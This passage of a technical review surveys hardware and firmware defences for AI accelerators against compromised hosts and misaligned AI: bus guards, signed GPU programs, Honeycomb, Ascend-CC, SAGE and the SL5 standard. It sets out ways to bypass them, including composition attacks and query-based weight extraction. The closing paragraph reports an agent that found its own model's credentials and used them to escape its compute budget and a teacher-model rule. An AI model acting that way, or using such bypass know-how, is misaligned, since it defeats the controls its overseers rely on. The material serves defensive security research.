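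That last rule wouldn't automatically extend to GPUs, because the NVIDIA cards that Guo and colleagues tested have no setting that stops them from running data as code. A GPU in this system would need such a setting, or the hypervisor would have to control everything that enters GPU memory and every command that starts a program. The hypervisor would also need to distinguish harmful requests from normal ones that use the same GPU program.

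Guillotine is a proposal without a prototype, so its slowdown is unknown. In the earlier B200 benchmark, each 4.51-millisecond step included about 185 launches. If a check added 10 microseconds to every launch and nothing else could run during the check, each step would take roughly 41% longer. Checking a prepared sequence of launches once would add much less time.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to let an AI developer prove that it follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne propose a security processor that monitors an accelerator and enforces the rules, inside an enclosure that resists tampering. They consider several positions for it, and the choice makes a large difference against a compromised host:

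- **On the chip**, the processor could check commands after the accelerator decodes them. Only the chip's manufacturer could add it, and existing chips would miss out.
- **In the network card**, it could limit traffic between servers, which large training runs need. It wouldn't stop a compromised host from starting a job on its own GPUs, because those commands don't pass through the network card.
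- **Around the accelerator**, it could cover every external connection and might work with existing chips. It would have to keep up with all of those connections and would face the same problem as a bus filter in interpreting what crosses them.

This is also a proposal, with no working prototype of the complete system. Limits on how much computing a developer uses are easier to enforce than rules about what a program does, because a guard can count operations or restrict bandwidth without determining the program's purpose.

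### The weak points of a separate guard

**A single point of failure** is HETEE's most obvious drawback. An attacker who takes over its controller controls every accelerator behind it, and a controller crash could stop them all. The controller in the 2019 version runs Linux and a full GPU driver, which is a lot of code to trust. Wang and colleagues count 1.4 million lines in NVIDIA's open-source driver for the operating system and 5 million in AMD's.

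A controller that accepts only three kinds of message should be easier to defend than an ordinary server's operating system, which is also a single point of failure but usually runs many more programs and has many more ways in. That advantage disappears if the same administrator accounts manage both the controller and the server, because malware or a misaligned AI that stole those accounts could reconfigure the controller.

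Bandwidth becomes a problem when several accelerators share one guard. With ResNet50 and batches of 16 images, the 2019 HETEE prototype lost about 1% of its throughput on one GPU and 39% on four. With batches of 64, the four-GPU loss fell to 7% because each transfer gave the GPUs more work. Part of the loss came from the prototype's detour through the host, so a finished controller should do better. The hardware was fairly cheap, at an estimated $2,779 to guard eight GPUs, or about 4% of the price of eight V100s at the time.

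In modern AI servers, much of the traffic travels over direct links between the GPUs, which a filter on PCIe doesn't cover. An H100's NVLink connections can carry 900 GB/s in total, about seven times as much as its PCIe connection, so a filter on both would need to be extremely fast.

Operators can avoid some of this by placing all the GPUs that share an NVLink network behind the same guard. An attacker then can't use the links to get around the guard without already controlling one of those GPUs. Graviton left protection across several GPUs to later work, and the ITX prototype doesn't encrypt the links between its accelerators.

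**Dependence on manufacturers** varies with the guard's position. Graviton and ITX need a changed accelerator, and HIX needs a changed CPU. A bus controller works with chips that an operator already owns, but it still needs evidence that those chips are genuine and run unaltered firmware. Of the 44 accelerators that Wang and colleagues found in existing designs, 34 had no attestation. Among the manufacturers surveyed, only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had a complete attestation system on particular accelerators.

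The controller's builder would also need to know the accelerator's command format to check what the accelerator is about to run. NVIDIA publishes only part of that format and could change it with a new GPU generation or driver.

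## Letting only approved programs run on the GPU

Encryption and attestation can prove that a program came from the right confidential VM and arrived intact, but not that the program is acceptable. An attacker inside that VM can therefore run any program on the GPU.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists several such problems that confidential computing doesn't solve, including a malicious guest image (the software a VM starts with), vulnerable code inside the VM, and a compromised administrator of the service that releases keys.

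An AI system that writes or deploys code may well already be inside the protected system. In *Athanor* (2026), AI agents spent about four days on post-training research (training an existing model further) and launched the GPU jobs themselves. Those jobs held the GPUs for 3,086 of the 3,315 GPU-hours available. If one of the agents had been misaligned, an encrypted link would still have delivered its programs to the GPUs.

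To stop such an attacker, something has to check the program itself, and the check has to run somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

### A signature on every GPU program

NVIDIA's and AMD's data-centre GPUs already check signatures on their firmware. An accelerator could treat GPU programs in much the same way:

1. A build server compiles the program into its final machine code for one model of GPU.
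2. Reviewers approve the program, and the server signs a hash of the machine code with the owner's private key.
3. The driver delivers the code and the signature to the accelerator.
4. The accelerator copies the code into memory that neither the host nor any GPU program can write to, then checks the signature with the owner's public key.
5. When a launch command arrives, the accelerator confirms that it points to the start of a program in that memory, and refuses any other address.

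Without the last step, an attacker could send a hostile program as data and launch it from there.

The trusted base would include the accelerator, its firmware, the build server and whoever holds the signing key, but not the host's driver. The accelerator would check each program's signature once, when the program is loaded, so the check should add little time to each launch. But the owner would have to install the public key in a way that the host couldn't repeat, or a compromised host could replace the key with its own.

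Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a way to check programs in software when the accelerator can't check them itself. A small program called a loader runs in its own virtual machine and acts as a "virtual accelerator" for the rest of the server. It accepts only programs signed by the company's build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. Most of the server's software stays outside the loader, so it can change often without weakening the check.

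An attacker who took over that outer software could still send requests to the model, but could not launch a new GPU program. The protection fails if the attacker can reach the GPU without going through the loader. Anthropic therefore relies on the hypervisor to keep the virtual machines apart, and on its computing providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Anthropic presents the design as early research.

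### Analysing a program before it loads

The protection a signature gives depends on how carefully the program was reviewed before signing. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) automates part of that review by analysing a program's machine code before it loads. Its validator proves that the program can access only the memory it has permission to use and can't jump to instructions the validator hasn't examined. It does this without working out what the program is for.

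Take a program that writes the same number into every element of a list. It runs in 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes at

address = start + 4 × (256 × block + thread)

Blocks are numbered 0 to 127 and threads 0 to 255, so the largest value in the brackets is 32,767. The write for that value begins 131,068 bytes after the start of the list, and the program touches 131,072 bytes in total.

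The list's starting address isn't available during validation because the application supplies it at launch. So the developer adds a precondition, a rule that the launch arguments must satisfy. Here the list must start more than 131,076 bytes below the top of the program's private memory. If it does, every thread's writes stay inside that memory. Honeycomb checks the address at each launch and doesn't start the program if the address breaks the rule.

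Honeycomb keeps code and arguments in memory that GPU programs can't change, so a program can't rewrite itself after it passes validation. The validator also rejects jumps to addresses computed at run time. This should block return-oriented programming, which depends on changing where a function returns.

Two monitors enforce the results:

- One sits inside the application's confidential VM, with more privilege than that VM's operating system. It runs the validator and controls the command queue, so even an attacker who takes over the operating system can't launch a program that failed.
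- The other runs beneath the GPU driver in a separate virtual machine. It checks the driver's register writes and its changes to the GPU's page tables. While modelling how the driver should behave, the team found five bugs in AMD's Linux driver, which the driver's developers have since fixed.

When a program reads a number from memory and uses it as a position in a list, the validator can't predict which memory location the program will access. The developer then has to add a check that runs with the program. Training a small GPT model required 44 such checks, mostly because of its sorting routines, while the image classifier ResNet18 and the language model BERT needed none. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in AI models, is regular enough for the validator to analyze.

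Honeycomb protects other people's data from a hostile program, but an attacker who only wants computing power can write code that follows its rules. Honeycomb would still accept a program that mined cryptocurrency in its own memory or ran an unapproved copy of a model.

### Two harmless programs that leak data together

Approving programs one by one leaves another gap, because the host can still choose their order and arguments. Suppose a GPU holds a tiny secret model W, whose four weights form the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5). The owner has approved three programs:

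- **Copy** moves numbers from one place in GPU memory to another.
- **Multiply** multiplies W by an input and writes the answer to a results buffer.
- **Send** transfers the results buffer to the host.

In a normal job, a user supplies the input (1, 2). Copy puts it in the GPU's workspace, multiply computes (3×1 + 1×2, 2×1 + 5×2), and send returns (5, 12).

A compromised host could instead use copy to move the first row of W into the results buffer, then launch send to receive 3 and 1. Doing the same with the second row would give it 2 and 5. Both programs have valid signatures, and each looks harmless alone because copy never moves data off the GPU and send transfers only the results buffer.

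If the accelerator enforces the order copy, multiply, send, the multiply step overwrites the stolen row before the send step can transfer it. This works only if the approval also covers the arguments. Otherwise the host could make the multiply step write its output somewhere else and leave the stolen row in place.

The owner could also combine the three steps into one program, called a fused kernel, and approve only that. The kernel reads the input, does the multiplication and sends only the answer, so the host has no separate copy command to misuse. The kernel must still check its arguments, or the host could point it at the wrong memory.

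Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of leak a composition attack and report that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. They consider both remedies promising. Fusing programs doesn't require the manufacturer's help, but it may complicate an organisation's software.

### How Ascend-CC checks the order

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, built an order check into the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator. Their design treats the whole host as hostile and doesn't need a confidential VM. It assumes that one party owns the model and another supplies the data:

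1. The model's owner compiles the model on a trusted computer and encrypts its weights and programs. The owner also computes an authentication tag over the programs in their proper order and gives it to the data's owner.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the accelerator and fills a queue with tasks. Each task contains the address of the program it will run.
3. The host sends those addresses to the data's owner, who returns one tag over the list of addresses and another over the model owner's tag.
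4. The host asks the accelerator to start. The accelerator first cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue.
5. The accelerator computes a tag over the addresses in the queue and stops if it doesn't match the one from the data's owner.
6. It decrypts the programs one at a time and checks both their contents and their order.
7. If everything matches, it decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the output with the data owner's key before letting the host read it.

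In the example above, the sequence "copy, send" would produce a different tag from "copy, multiply, send", so the accelerator would stop before decrypting any weights.

The tags cover the programs and their addresses, but apparently not every address a task reads from or writes to. A separate rule lets the host copy out only the memory set aside for output. If a host still redirected some weights into that memory, it would receive them encrypted. But a host working with the data's owner could decrypt them, so a stronger version would also tag the task's arguments.

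The model's owner decides which sequence is correct, so a misaligned AI that prepared the model could approve a harmful one. To keep a host's own models off the accelerator, an operator would also have to restrict who can act as the model's owner.

### Checking an unmodified GPU with a stopwatch

Ivanov and colleagues wanted to verify what an ordinary A100 was running without changing its hardware or firmware. Their system, SAGE, uses a verifier inside an Intel SGX enclave on the CPU.

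The verifier sends the GPU a checking program and random numbers. The program reads its own code in an unpredictable pattern and computes a checksum, using all 108 of the GPU's multiprocessors. The verifier compares the checksum with its own and measures how long the GPU took. An attacker who changed the checking program would need extra instructions to hide the change, which would take more time.

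If the answer is right and arrives on time, the GPU and the verifier agree on a secret key. The checking program then hashes the user's program so that the verifier can confirm it, and passes control directly to the user's program so that no other program can start in between.

A normal run took 0.4941 seconds on average, and the team set the time limit at 0.4964 seconds. When they added one instruction that did nothing, the run took at least 0.4966 seconds, which is over the limit.

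But this version left out SAGE's defence against an attacker who runs an altered checking program while computing the checksum over a clean copy stored elsewhere. The defence makes the checking program rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. The version with this defence used only 75% of the GPU's peak performance, which leaves an attacker spare capacity in which to hide extra work.

SAGE also trusts the GPU driver and NVIDIA's supporting software, which run outside the enclave, so the prototype doesn't fully resist a compromised host, the threat it was built for. Ivanov and colleagues suggest moving the driver into the enclave, which would fix this but put more code inside it. Even then, SAGE would only detect a wrong program, and couldn't prevent the host from running one between checks.

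The three research systems compare as follows:

| System | Trusted base | Prototype | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | AMD's confidential VM, the GPU, and 82,738 lines of monitors, validator and supporting code | AMD RX 6900 XT, a gaming card | From 11% faster to 27% slower across 23 applications; 2% slower for BERT |
| Ascend-CC | The accelerator and its firmware | Huawei Ascend 910A with modified firmware | Generally under 0.1% for Llama models; 0.9–16% for a model with 125 million parameters |
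| SAGE | The CPU and its SGX enclave, the GPU, its driver and supporting software | Unmodified NVIDIA A100 | About half a second for each check, then almost nothing |

Honeycomb's code is much smaller than the roughly 1.5 million lines of Linux kernel and driver code it removes from the trusted base. Its faster results come from the team's simpler driver, not from the validation. The prototype ran the GPU driver's virtual machine without AMD's memory protection because the team had trouble passing the card through to a protected VM. The 2025 and 2026 software attacks on SEV-SNP would also undermine the confidential VM that Honeycomb needs.

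Launching an empty program took 25.06 microseconds on Honeycomb and 13.15 on ordinary Linux. Work that consists of many short programs therefore slows down most, as it does with NVIDIA's confidential computing.

Ascend-CC has the smallest trusted base and the lowest overhead on large models. The overhead is higher when a model is small or its input is short, because there is less computation to overlap with the encryption. Ascend-CC also made the small model take 50–71% longer to load, but made no measurable difference to loading the Llama models.

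### What the SL5 standard asks for

The SL5 standard turns several of these ideas into requirements. It is for AI companies that need to resist the most capable state attackers, and the task force behind it wants them to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, applies its strictest rules to "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks that hold a company's most sensitive models. They are unrelated to the CPU enclaves described above.

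Accelerators in a Weight Enclave have to meet three requirements:

- The accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can access, and the host can't override this even with full privileges.
- The accelerator accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer.
- It checks a signature on all the code it runs, including the individual GPU programs that make up a job.

These requirements depend on each other. A program's signature is of little use if the host can overwrite the program after the signature check, or if altered firmware can skip it. The standard also requires organisations to prevent composition attacks, for example by enforcing an approved order or allowing only fused programs.

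Current hardware does not do this well enough. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on a protected environment on the CPU for both memory isolation and code verification. The attacks on confidential VMs show that this reliance is a weakness. The standard advises companies to approach manufacturers during chip design, because new security features take years to develop.

It is also unclear whether the requirements are practical. The standard leaves open whether order checks and fused programs are feasible for training, running and fine-tuning models or for studying their internals, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the standard's developers are building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies. This work may help to answer these questions.

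This version has no measures specific to misaligned AI. Thiergart and colleagues argue that defences against states also counter much of the threat from misaligned AI, and they expect later versions to address it more directly.

The overlap is greatest in protecting weights from theft. Inside a Weight Enclave, the standard bans interactive coding and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs. Elsewhere on the company's network, it allows AI-written experiments to run without full human review, on confined machines with limited privileges. This seems a sensible compromise between protecting weights and keeping research moving. But an AI system can still run its own GPU programs there, so the signature rule does much less to prevent it from misusing computing power.

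### Why approving every program is hard

Run-time compilation is an obstacle for programs written in Triton, a popular Python-based language for GPU programs, as well as for those shipped as PTX. *KernelOPT* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and speed up GPU programs. One of its prompts calls for at least four configurations of a Triton program so that an automatic tuner can choose the fastest. Each configuration can produce different machine code, so an approval scheme has to cover all of them.

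An owner could compile every version of a GPU program in advance and sign each one. This suits a company that serves the same model for weeks. The alternative is to let a trusted compiler sign its own output, but compilers are large. Mai and colleagues put the one for their AMD card at two million lines. The compiler would also sign a hostile program if an attacker gave it hostile source code.

Analysis at loading time handles this problem better because it examines the finished machine code, however it was produced. Honeycomb validated all the programs for its GPT training job in 162 milliseconds. Building a similar validator for NVIDIA's GPUs would be harder because NVIDIA publishes little about its machine code. Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the A100's instruction format from samples.

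PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models, makes it harder to check the order of tasks. In its default mode, it sends each operation to the accelerator as soon as the researcher's code reaches it, so there is no complete list of tasks to approve beforehand. Dhar and colleagues instead start from a compiled model whose tasks are already known.

Research code changes constantly, but an experiment that changes the training data or the learning rate can use the same GPU programs as the previous one. A list of approved programs might therefore stay valid for many experiments, while a list of approved sequences would need frequent updates. The list of programs could still be long. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta had more than 8,000 GPU programs written in Triton alone. If each had four tuned versions, Meta would have to approve over 32,000 pieces of machine code, and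 more for each new generation of GPU.

AI systems now write many of these programs, which makes human review harder to keep up. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents produce programs for NVIDIA's B200 without any hand-written CUDA code. One program ran 1.71 times as fast as the standard version, slightly better than the top result in the agent-assisted part of a public contest. An owner who allowed only programs that people had written, or could easily read, might lose some of that speed.

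The usual tests compare a new program's outputs with those of a trusted version. They catch mistakes, but a program that misbehaved only on one rare input could still pass. Automatic analysis could at least confine such a program to its own memory, and reviewers could then focus on whether it computes the right result.

**Signing keys** become an obvious target once the GPU runs only signed programs. Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (2026) describes one way to limit the damage from a stolen key. The company, which runs a public library of AI models and GPU programs, has a new signing system that creates short-lived keys. The system also checks that a signature came from a trusted build process using a trusted copy of the source code. As of July 2026, users could check these signatures themselves, but the software didn't yet do so automatically when loading a program.

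Short-lived keys make theft less useful, so an attacker would be more likely to target the build process. A misaligned AI that maintained the build scripts, or whose approval counted as a review, could get a genuine signature on a hostile program without stealing a key. The SL5 standard calls for two people to authorise sensitive operations, such as those involving the keys that protect important models. That rule would help here only if both people examined the program themselves instead of relying on an AI system's summary.

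Owners would also need to withdraw approval from programs found to have bugs, so the accelerator needs the same kind of protection against old versions that it needs for firmware.

The hardest objection is that an attacker may not need a new program. Suppose the owner in the small example above has fixed the order and every address. A user can still submit the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The approved program returns (3, 2) and (1, 5), which are the two columns of W and therefore the whole model. Real models have many layers and don't reveal their weights so easily, but Dhar and colleagues say that Ascend-CC doesn't prevent attacks through repeated queries. They suggest that the model's owner limit the number of queries or add noise to the input.

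An attacker could also swap in a dangerous model that uses the same approved programs. Guillotine's ban on new executable pages wouldn't prevent this either, because weights are data.

Owners can sign the weights as well as the code. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out a framework for signing models, and Ascend-CC already checks the weights' authentication tags before running a model. This works well for a finished model, but during training the weights change at every step. The owner can't sign them in advance and has to control the training data and the code that starts the job instead.

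A signature check can't stop an AI agent from getting around its limits when it doesn't need a new GPU program to do so, as happened in *RSIGym* (2026). The researchers gave Opus 5, an Anthropic model, a research task with a limited budget for computing services. Soon after starting, the agent found the credentials for its own model in its working environment. It tested whether requests made with them would count against the budget, found that they didn't, and made 15 successful requests, costing about six cents, before the researchers stopped the run. The requests also got around a rule that allowed the agent to use only one model as a teacher. The researchers found out because a second AI agent was monitoring the first one's activity and spending.
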